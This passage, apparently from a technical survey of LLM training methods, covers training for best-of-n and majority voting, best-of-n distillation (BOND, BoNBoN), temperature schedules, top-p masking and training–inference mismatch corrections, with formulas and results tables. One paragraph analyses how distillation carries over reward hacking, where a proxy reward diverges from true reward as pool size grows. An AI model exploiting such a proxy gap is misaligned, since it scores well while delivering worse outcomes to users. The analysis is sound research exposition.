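*Compute Aligned Training* covers more rules by multiplying each ordinary gradient by a weight, at almost no extra cost. When a model imitates correct answers and will have n attempts with a perfect verifier, the weight is

n·p^(n−1) · (1 − p)/(1 − p^n)

The extra factor appears because imitation learning maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. Chow and colleagues derive the same weight for a version of their method that learns only from correct responses. The weight is close to 1 for problems the model almost never solves and close to 0 for easy ones.

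The main experiment trained copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, each for a different number of attempts, and tested each copy with every one of those numbers. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once.

| Trained for | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt (ordinary training) | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| 4 attempts | 15.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| 16 attempts | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
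| 64 attempts | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The copies in each column differ only in their training, and the best is the one trained for that number of attempts. If the scores are independent, the gain of 7.8 points at 64 attempts is about 2.6 standard errors, while the loss of 2.3 points at one attempt is only about one standard error. Still, single-attempt scores fall steadily as the number of attempts used in training grows, as expected from the weights.

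The same approach works for reinforcement learning. A copy trained for 16 attempts solved 40.0% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 35.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

For majority voting, which returns the most common answer, the weight is largest when the right answer is close to winning. Suppose an answer needs 6 of 16 votes to win. If each vote has a 35% chance of going to that answer, raising that chance by one percentage point raises the answer's chance of winning by about 3.4 points. At 5% or 70%, the same increase adds less than 0.05 points. Training for 16 votes raised 16-vote accuracy from 23.6% to 25.9%, a gain of less than one standard error.

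In protein design experiments, training for best-of-n raised the quality of a single sample in one task and lowered it in another. In the first task, the reward had a modest peak, then a heavily penalized range, then a higher and narrower peak. Ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at the modest peak, with a reward of 3.18 per sequence. Training for best-of-8 tolerated failures, which helped the model explore and reach the higher peak, with a reward of 9.82 per sequence. The second task required a different kind of sequence for each input. There, training for best-of-4 raised the reward of the best of four sequences from 8.02 to 9.05, but tolerating failures lowered the reward of a single sequence from 7.26 to 5.82.

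### Distilling best-of-n into one sample

Best-of-n requires n responses to every prompt. Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that one sample imitates the best of n samples from the original model. This moves the computation into training instead of repeating it for every input, which is how *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning.

The target is the exact best-of-n distribution, p(y) = π(y) · n · x(y)^(n−1), where π is the original model and x(y) is the percentile of response y.

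BOND, by Sessa and colleagues (2024), trains a policy q to minimize a mixture of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p). Minimizing KL(p‖q) amounts to imitating responses that best-of-n selected. Substituting the formula for p into KL(q‖p) shows that minimizing it is the same as maximizing

(n − 1) · E[log x(y)] − KL(q‖π)

This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the percentile and β is n − 1.

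Unlike InfAlign's exponential, the logarithm rewards gains at low percentiles more than equal gains at high ones. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th raises log x by 0.18, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it by 0.11. Avoiding poor responses matters more for a distilled model, which returns its only sample, than for a model whose poor candidates a verifier will discard.

BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), combines imitation of the best of n responses with a loss that compares the best response with the worst. Under the ideal distribution, the log-probability of the best response minus that of the worst exceeds the same difference under π by an average of

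(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards this margin, so developers don't need to choose one by trial.

Exact distillation carries over any reward hacking, because the distilled model returns the same responses with the same probabilities as best-of-n. In the earlier example, a response at proxy percentile x has a true reward of x − x^12, so a model distilled from best-of-8 earns 0.49 on average from one sample. Applying best-of-10 to the distilled model is equivalent to applying best-of-80 to the original, and the average true reward falls to 0.12. A pool size that is safe for a model may therefore be harmful for its distilled version.

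An inexact imitation of best-of-n could hack the proxy reward more or less than best-of-n itself. Testing this would require comparing the two at equal proxy reward, using an independent measure of quality.

Greedy choice changes a distilled model's behaviour again. The most likely whole response maximizes log π(y) + (n − 1)·log x(y). For n = 32, if a response at the 99th reward percentile is one-ninth as likely under π as a competitor, it is chosen only if the competitor is below about the 92nd percentile. Distilling from a larger n gives reward more influence over this choice.

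### Temperature that falls within a response

The experiments so far change what training rewards, but developers can also change how a model samples its training responses. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, start each response at a high temperature and lower it as the response continues. They argue that early tokens determine the approach to a problem, while later randomness mostly introduces errors. Their method, Exploratory Annealed Decoding, sets the temperature at token t to

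T(t) = max(1 + T_max − exp(t/d), T_min)

with T_max = 1.2. The constant d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, since responses get longer during training.

Yang and colleagues set T_min to 0.1 for their smaller models. At the start of training, the temperature drops below 1 after about 5 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 19, so almost all of a long response is chosen nearly greedily. After 1,000 training steps, the temperature reaches those values at about 920 and 3,730 tokens. The method therefore adds early exploration and also makes much of the training text resemble low-temperature output. For a 7-billion-parameter model, very low temperatures produced plausible but wrong solutions, so they raised T_min to 0.8.

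They support the schedule with measurements showing that average entropy falls over the course of a response. They also present this fall as a consequence of information theory, but no general law requires it. For example, a model that always opens with the same phrase has zero entropy during that phrase and may have much more afterwards. Their implementation allows for this by holding T at 1 for a fixed number of opening tokens, where models often write stock phrases.

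The schedule gave a higher chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts than fixed training temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. This advantage shrank when training used more responses per problem. The schedule also improved majority voting for most numbers of votes in models that had received no further training, so some of its benefit may come from better samples rather than better exploration.

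If a model is sampled at a different temperature but optimized at T = 1, its token probabilities differ between the two steps. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the rarer one has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion at T = 0.1. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sampled token by its probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. These weights can become very large, so Yang and colleagues cap them. The capped correction was necessary for lasting gains on a stricter measure, which scores the worst of 16 responses.

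### Learned temperatures

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model learns its own temperatures. At each token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to choose whether to keep the current temperature or draw a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The same reward trains this network and the language model in alternating updates. The loss uses the temperatures recorded during sampling, which avoids the mismatch that Exploratory Annealed Decoding has to correct.

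They compared this method, IntroLLM, with fixed temperatures, the falling schedule and TAMPO, which learns one temperature for a whole response. They trained Qwen3 base models on MATH with each method. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, averaged over six tests, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts, averaged over three.

| Temperature in training | 1.7B, one attempt | 1.7B, eight attempts | 4B, one attempt | 4B, eight attempts |
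|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

The falling temperature schedule barely outperforms the best fixed temperature. It beats a fixed temperature of 1.2 by about 0.05 points on single attempts, but beats a fixed temperature of 1.0 by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.2 points for the larger one. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement over 1.0 by fixing the temperature at 1.2.

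IntroLLM did best on average, but its largest lead depends on very few problems. With eight attempts, the 4B model led TAMPO by 4.3 points. It solved two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and two more of the 40 in AMC 2023, which together account for 3.9 of those points.

Each method also kept its own temperature rule at test time, so the table can't separate the effect of better weights from that of better test-time sampling. Testing all the trained models at one fixed temperature, and again with greedy decoding, would show how much of IntroLLM's lead comes from its weights.

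The learned temperatures rose with problem difficulty and were high at words such as "assume" and "consider". On average they fell over the course of a response, much as the fixed schedule does. Changing the temperature more often did not always help. On three tests, the 4B model averaged 50.8% when it could keep the previous temperature, 49.4% with one learned temperature per prompt, and 47.9% when it had to draw a new one at every token.

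### Temperature that changes over training

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, so a fixed temperature gives less and less exploration. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, raise the temperature after each training step just enough to restore the entropy measured at the start. Their rule is

new T = T · (1 + T·log(H₀/H) / (log V + log log V))

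where H₀ is the starting entropy, H is the current entropy and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and T = 1, a 10% fall in entropy raises the temperature by only 0.7%. A second version lowers the entropy target by 10% over the last two-fifths of training.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and tested it at T = 1. The scores are averages over three training runs.

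| Method | Four tests, 1 attempt | Four tests, 16 attempts | AIME 2024, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO at T = 1 | 51.2% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 49.7% | 78.4% | 23.2% |
| GRPO with adjusted temperature | 51.4% | 81.8% | 27.2% |
| Adjusted temperature, then lower entropy target | 51.9% | 80.7% | 26.1% |

Holding entropy steady mainly improved results over 16 attempts. Lowering the entropy target late in training slightly improved single-attempt results but lost part of the gain over 16 attempts.

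The entropy bonus did worse than plain GRPO. Liao and colleagues explain that when every response to a problem earns the same reward, GRPO's update is zero and the bonus alone changes the weights. Such problems become more common as the model improves. Changing the temperature avoids this because it adds no gradient of its own.

The full method, which has the larger reported gains, also gives harder problems more training responses. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.5% to 42.8%. The temperature rule and late reduction alone reached 39.8%.

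The adjusted runs also finished training at temperatures above 1, while all tests used T = 1. Part of their advantage over plain GRPO could come from this drop in temperature.

### When sampling excludes tokens but the loss does not

Top-k and top-p sampling create a mismatch that importance sampling can't fully correct. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 excludes the last one. Sampling then draws the first two with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21, but an ordinary loss still uses 0.75 and 0.20, which are 0.95 times as large. Over 100 such tokens, the two probabilities of the whole text differ by a factor of about 170.

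A weight of 0.95 would correct the first two tokens, but no weight can correct for the third, because sampling never draws it. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns off top-p sampling in its experiments for this reason. Its formula for the distance between two policies averages over sampled tokens and is exact only if sampling can reach every token the trained policy allows. In the three-token example, the true distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.05, but an average over sampled tokens gives 0.025.

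The mismatch also lets training change the probabilities of tokens that it never samples. When a response fails, the update lowers the probabilities of its tokens, and under the full softmax some of that probability moves to excluded tokens, although no sampled response gives evidence that they are better. When a response succeeds, the update lowers the excluded tokens' probabilities, again without evidence.

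DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. The software records which tokens sampling allowed at each position, and the loss calculation masks out the others before computing the softmax. In the example, sampling and the loss calculation then both give probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21, and the excluded token's score receives no gradient at that position.

Training must reuse the mask from the original sampling step. If the software recomputed the mask after an update, a sampled token could fall outside it and get zero probability. Reusing the mask makes the training calculation consistent, but it doesn't add exploration, because the model still can't learn whether an excluded token would have led to a better answer.

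### Differences between training and inference software

Rounding, which made repeated greedy runs differ in earlier experiments, also affects training. Reinforcement learning usually generates responses with fast inference software and computes gradients with separate training software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even with the same weights. This mismatch changes the input to the selection rule but not the rule itself, so it is not a selection gap.

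Hard selection inside a model can amplify these differences. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few component networks, chosen by score. When two scores nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which networks are chosen, and the effects spread to later layers. In *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found only small differences in a model without such routing but occasional very large ones in a mixture-of-experts model.

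They separate the disagreement between the programs from the model's confidence. If the training software gives the sampled token probability p, the importance weight is

p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for that token. At ε = 1, the weight is 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap on the weight therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, even when the programs disagree just as much about confident ones.

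Applying the full weight is unbiased but unstable. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, exp(ε) averaged about 7, while its square averaged about 9 million, so a few tokens could dominate an update. Yu and colleagues cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant. This limits exp(ε) to 1 + λ, so the cap allows the same amount of disagreement at every level of confidence. Their method had the highest average accuracy among the corrections they tested on three models.

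The cap needed an exception for tokens with very high probability, because for these it became tighter than the rounding error in the stored probabilities. Without the exception, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Developers can also reduce the disagreement itself by using more precise numbers, or by recording the routing choices during sampling and replaying them in training, much as Keep Sampling Mask replays excluded tokens.

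Old weights cause a separate mismatch. Large training systems often generate responses while the weights change, so a response may come from an earlier version of the model. *Stale but Stable* splits the log of the importance weight into a sum of two terms, one for the changed weights and one for the software. A test score stayed near 0.30 when the weights used for sampling lagged by one update, but when they lagged by up to eight, it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

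### Judging updates by the deployed policy

In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that these corrections often serve the wrong objective. The corrections stabilize the policy as the training software computes it, but users receive responses from the inference software. An update can improve the training version of the policy while making the inference version worse.

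Let J be expected reward, π the policy in the training software and μ the policy in the inference software. The change that users experience after an update is

J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)]

Suppose an update raises accuracy in the training software from 60% to 62%, while accuracy in the inference software falls from 59.5% to 59%. The three terms are −3, +2 and +0.5 points, which add up to −0.5. Ordinary training tries to increase only the second term, the change in accuracy in the training software.

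The method first uses capped importance weights to propose an update that improves on the policy that generated the responses. It then loads the updated model into the inference software and generates answers to validation problems. If the probability of good answers relative to bad ones is noticeably higher in the training software than in the inference software, the method rejects the update and restores the previous model.

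They tested this on Qwen3 models whose inference software stored numbers in only eight bits, which increases the mismatch. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 52.2% | 65.7% |
| Corrected updates with the acceptance test | 54.0% | 66.7% |

For the 4B model, corrected updates alone reached 65.4%, and the acceptance test alone reached 62.8%, below plain GRPO. Rejecting bad updates prevented a collapse but didn't produce better ones. Slowing training down doesn't fully explain the test's effect, because a control that rejected 67% of updates at random still collapsed, while the acceptance test rejected 54% and remained stable.

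Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee improvement with every update. The test estimates the gap between the two policies from their probabilities on sampled answers, so it can accept a harmful update or reject a useful one. It also evaluates the policy that generates training responses, which matches the deployed policy only if deployment uses the same software and sampling settings. If the deployed model decodes greedily, the validation answers would also have to be decoded greedily, because an update can improve accuracy on sampled answers even if the greedy answer is wrong.
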